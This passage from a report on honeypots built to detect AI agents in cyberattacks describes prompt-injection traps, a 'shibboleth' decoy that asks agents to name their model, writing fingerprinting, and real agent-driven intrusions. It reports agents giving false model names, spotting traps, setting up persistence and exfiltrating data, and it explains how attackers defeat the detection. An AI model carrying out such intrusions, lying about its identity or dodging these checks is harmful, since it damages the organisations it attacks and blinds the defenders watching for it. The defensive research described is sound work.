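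No agent gave its own name in any of the 30 runs. The agents sent 27 posts to the address, but each was empty, contained a placeholder such as "test-model", or repeated the name Mixtral.

This would still count as a success for Palisade's original purpose, since a post that reads "test-model" reveals a model as well as cat8193 did. But all the agents identified the message as a prompt injection during the attack. Pasquini and colleagues excluded the runs in which an agent had read the word "trap" in the name of the laboratory's own machine. In 12 of the 21 remaining injection runs, the agent called the server a honeypot or a trap. The agents continued their attacks but told their operators, and one recommended flagging the server as a trap meant for AI agents.

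An operator who reads such a report can skip that server in the next campaign or tell later agents to ignore such messages. The honeypot's count would then fall even if the number of attackers had not changed, which is a serious weakness in an early warning system. The experiment had only three runs for each model and version of the decoy, and it used MCP instead of a plain SSH login, so the exact rates may not carry over.

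### Requests that an agent has a reason to answer

Pasquini and colleagues propose a replacement they call a shibboleth trap, after the biblical story in which guards identified enemies by how they pronounced a word. The visitor can get what it came for only by doing something that reveals what it is.

Their MCP decoy appears to hold keys and passwords for electricity substations. When an agent tries to open a session, the server returns an error that requires the agent to name its model. MCP has an optional feature that lets a server request text from the agent's model, so the requirement looks like an ordinary technical detail. If the agent gives a placeholder or a commonly borrowed name, the server rejects it and repeats the requirement.

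Once the session is open, the agent can request the keys, which are fake. The server releases them only after it has accepted three documents about the planned change: a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to reverse it. Many companies require similar records from their engineers.

In the experiment that also tested the injections, this version of the decoy obtained the true model name in 14 of 15 runs. None of the agents treated the requirement as hostile during the attack, though two of nine mentioned it when the researchers later asked whether anything had seemed suspicious. Pasquini and colleagues concede that such a requirement is not clearly distinct from a prompt injection. Unlike an injection, though, the text contains no order addressed to a language model and doesn't interrupt the agent's task.

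The written records are a second clue to which model is attacking, because models differ in wording and layout. The researchers' software splits each text into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to sequences that few texts share. It averages the results into a list of numbers, *f*, which is the visit's fingerprint. For each known model *m*, it keeps a similar list, *T*<sub>m</sub>, from earlier attacks. It picks the model with the highest value of cos(*f* − μ, *T*<sub>m</sub> − μ), where μ is the average of all the stored fingerprints. The cosine is close to 1 when the two lists differ from μ in nearly the same pattern.

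Pasquini and colleagues tested 15 models in several harnesses and on seven kinds of attack task. Using names and writing together, they identified the right model in 90% to 92% of runs on two decoys. On a third decoy, which used SSH and collected no long texts, they identified the right model from names alone 84% of the time.

Most of this accuracy comes from the names. Guesses based on the writing alone were right in only 36% to 54% of runs, compared with about 7% for random guesses. Agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs without being told to. One agent on Grok 4.6 sent 123 opening messages that gave 41 different names, spelled in 69 ways. The researchers therefore use the first name that has the right format and isn't on a list of commonly borrowed names.

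A separate decoy identifies the harness. It leaves three passwords and access tokens in a log and delays its reply to one request by 150 seconds. Some harnesses hide part of a password before the model reads it, so a shortened password in a later request points to a particular harness. How long the visitor waits before giving up on the delayed request shows the harness's time limit. In tests with four harnesses, these clues identified the right one in 92% of runs.

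An attacker can defeat the question about names with one line of instructions. When Pasquini and colleagues told agents to give a false name, the agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of the names fell from 95% to 8%. The researchers propose trusting a name only if they have writing samples from that model, and otherwise identifying the model from its writing. This raised accuracy to 79%, but the false names in the test all belonged to models outside their collection. An attacker who told a DeepSeek agent to call itself GLM-5.3 would get past this check, because the collection includes both.

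Every visitor in these controlled tests was an AI agent launched by the researchers. The tests measure how well a trap identifies the model behind an agent, but not how often it mistakes scripts or people for agents. The closest figure to a detection rate is 87%, the share of SSH runs in which the agent named any model at all. That is encouraging for a decoy like Palisade's. But each agent had only one target, and an agent working through thousands of servers might skip one that requires paperwork.

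Pasquini and colleagues have also put a few traps on the internet. These recorded some real attacks, though the researchers describe such findings as sparse. One attack was by DeepSeek-V4.1 in DeepSeek's own harness, and their tests had included neither the model nor the harness. Attackers can build agents that recognise decoys, so operators will have to keep changing theirs.

### Attacks by AI agents elsewhere

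The Palisade decoys were online in September 2025, when Anthropic detected a campaign that used Claude Code to target about thirty organisations. Anthropic calls the campaign GTG-1002 and estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. The attackers had chosen their targets, so ten decoys with no connection to those organisations had almost no chance of recording the campaign.

A campaign in September 2026 came to light because the attacker had left a server open to anyone. According to Bot Mutiny's *Amazon* (2026), Amazon's analysts found the server running Cairn, a free program that coordinates several AI agents. The operator had given the agents a list of addresses at East Asian universities and the goal of gaining command-line access, and the agents chose the steps themselves. They found and exploited a flaw that Amazon judged, with high confidence, to be previously unknown.

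One of the Cairn operations, against a database, failed after 148 actions in about 16 hours, an average of six and a half minutes per action. Even if each action included several commands, the agent was far too slow to pass Palisade's timing test for AI, which requires a reply within about 1.7 seconds.

The closest parallel to Palisade's work is the set of findings Amazon published on 3 December 2026 from its honeypot network, MadPot. MadPot records nearly two billion interactions a day. If those interactions are comparable to the ones Palisade counted, MadPot logs as much traffic in 15 minutes as Palisade's ten decoys did in more than a year.

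Sugue (2026) reports in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target* that one MadPot decoy posed as an MCP server with invented tools for retrieving cloud passwords and running commands. A visitor requested the list of tools and used the right one to steal fake credentials 348 milliseconds after reading the descriptions. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and soon opened a second connection over SSH. In 12.7 minutes it carried out 94 actions without a syntax error. It set up scheduled jobs to keep its access, mapped storage and user accounts, and tried five ways of copying data out, changing method when one failed.

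Amazon concluded with "moderate confidence" that the visitor was an autonomous AI agent, based on how quickly it understood unfamiliar tools and on the timing of its actions. Antipov (2026) reports in *Профессия хакера тоже под угрозой автоматизации* that about a quarter of the actions followed each other within half a second, and that the longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, coincided with changes of tactics. Amazon ruled out an ordinary script, reasoning that it could not have called unfamiliar tools.

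That last argument is good but not decisive. MCP servers describe their tools in a standard format, so a programmer could write a script that looks for the word "credentials" and calls whatever tool it finds. The changes of method after failures are harder to explain without a model. But a person may have stepped in during the long pauses, which would make the agent less autonomous than it looked.

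The timing also shows that averages can mislead. Amazon's visitor took 94 actions in 12.7 minutes, with an average gap of about eight seconds. In the slower of their two published sessions, Reworr and Volkov found an average of 5.9 seconds and thought a person more likely. By that standard, Amazon's visitor was probably a person too, although many of its actions came too quickly for anyone to type.

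In another MadPot case, an attacker ran a team of AI agents through an exposed decoy model server, a machine that answers requests to a language model. The agents' tasks included guessing file server passwords and devising cryptocurrency frauds, and the attacker set up a chat channel for them to share results. This kind of decoy receives the attacker's instructions, so the defender doesn't have to infer from timing that a model is involved.

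### Attacks on AI software and installed attack tools

The most striking growth figures of late 2026 count attacks on AI software, not attacks by AI agents. Amazon's MadPot recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI software between January and March 2026 and 6.2 million between July and September, a rise of about 800%. For all other technologies that MadPot tracks, the rise was about 80%. Conventional scripts can attack AI software, and AI agents can attack other software, so these figures don't show how much agent activity grew. New flaws probably explain part of the increase, since nearly half of the attack methods used against AI software in 2026 exploited flaws first disclosed that year.

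Other figures are counts of installed tools. ARTEX is a ready-made hacking program that lets language models search for weaknesses and exploit them. The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026) reports 8,427 internet addresses with an exposed ARTEX console, the page from which a user controls the program. About 90% of them first appeared after ARTEX was removed from the code-sharing site GitHub, so the removal evidently did little to stop people installing it. But an installed copy may belong to a professional tester or a curious student, and it may never have attacked anyone. The figure also excludes careful criminals, who hide their consoles.

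The Shadowserver Foundation, which scans the internet for security problems, looks for 15 such frameworks every day. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) reports about 4,200 exposed copies on 23 November, up from just under 3,700 the day before. Most of the increase came from the PentestCode framework, whose count tripled to over 600. ARTEX made up around 70% of the total on most days, which would be roughly 3,000 copies. The figure of 8,427 is probably higher because it adds up addresses over a longer period, whereas Shadowserver counts those visible on a single day. Shadowserver warns that some of the frameworks may be used for authorised security testing.

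Shadowserver then compared its scans with its honeypot records. Between 9 and 23 November, more than 80 addresses that were running these frameworks interacted with its decoys over 10,000 times. This comparison comes closest to a count of attackers with AI agents, and it needs neither an injection nor a timing test. It can overcount, because the traffic from an address may come from an ordinary script on the same machine, and it can miss agents whose traffic the attacker sends through a different address.

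Palisade flagged seven addresses in fourteen months and Shadowserver flagged 80 in two weeks, but these counts can't give a growth rate because Shadowserver has a global network of sensors and identifies attackers differently. The 80 addresses are equal to about 2% of the number of exposed copies, so most people who had installed a framework apparently did not touch Shadowserver's decoys in those two weeks.

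### Why Palisade counted so few

The count may be low because the honeypot missed a rise in attacks by AI agents, because it sampled the wrong targets, or because AI agents really were rare in mass attacks on SSH servers.

Palisade's last published counts date from early 2026, so they don't cover that autumn. On 23 November, McCarthy and Ramati (2026), in *Agentic Attacks in the Wild*, reported "explosive growth in successful agentic attacks" over the previous three weeks. They work for Wiz, which sells cloud security and benefits from alarm about such attacks, but they support the claim with cases, including one in which an attacker's logs had leaked. The honeypot may also have missed a smaller, earlier rise, because it detected too few agents to reveal even a doubling and agents were becoming more resistant to the prompt injections it uses to detect them.

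The choice of targets probably matters more. GTG-1002 targeted selected organisations, and the Cairn operator targeted selected universities. McCarthy and Ramati describe intrusions into cloud systems and an attempt by a group aligned with the Chinese state to reach other companies through their software suppliers. Amazon's visitor used SSH, but only after stealing credentials from an MCP server. An isolated SSH decoy with a weak password would have recorded none of these attacks.

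Cost is a good explanation for the difference. A language model is worth paying for when an attacker can't know the next step in advance, as in an unfamiliar company network, but a script can already guess passwords for almost nothing. Palisade's result for mass SSH attacks therefore still largely holds, since the later evidence shows that detectable agents were very rare in those attacks up to early 2026.

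That could change if attackers can run models for free. Amazon lists using other people's computing power among the likely aims of attacks on AI systems, and the team of agents that MadPot observed was already guessing passwords. An attacker who runs agents on a hijacked model server has less reason to prefer a script.

### Adding agent detection to existing honeypots

Mittelsteadt and colleagues propose that organisations already running honeypots add ways to detect AI agents. *Detecting Offensive Cyber Agents*, a summary of their report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, presents such honeypots as one of several complementary layers. Another is a system of verifiable credentials that agents would carry when dealing with critical infrastructure.

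Existing honeypot operators run far more sensors than Palisade did. Palisade confirmed three agents on ten addresses in about fourteen months. At the same rate, 10,000 sensors would confirm about 200 a month, enough to reveal a doubling in agent attacks within weeks. One campaign could reach many sensors, so operators would need to count campaigns or addresses instead of single attempts. They could also place agent traps on the cloud services and MCP servers where agents turned up in 2026.

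The sensors are already in place, so most of the added work would be building traps and keeping them current. Pasquini and colleagues have automated much of this. In their system, one AI model designs a trap and criticises its realism, then agents running on five other models attack it three times each before the next revision, for a total of 15 simulated attacks per round. Operators would have to repeat the process as new models appear and attackers learn the old traps.

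With more sensors, the warning from Mittelsteadt and colleagues about untested detection signals would still apply, and the network would still miss an attacker who works from a list of chosen victims. Finding those attacks depends on the victims' own records and on the companies that supply the models, as it did with GTG-1002.
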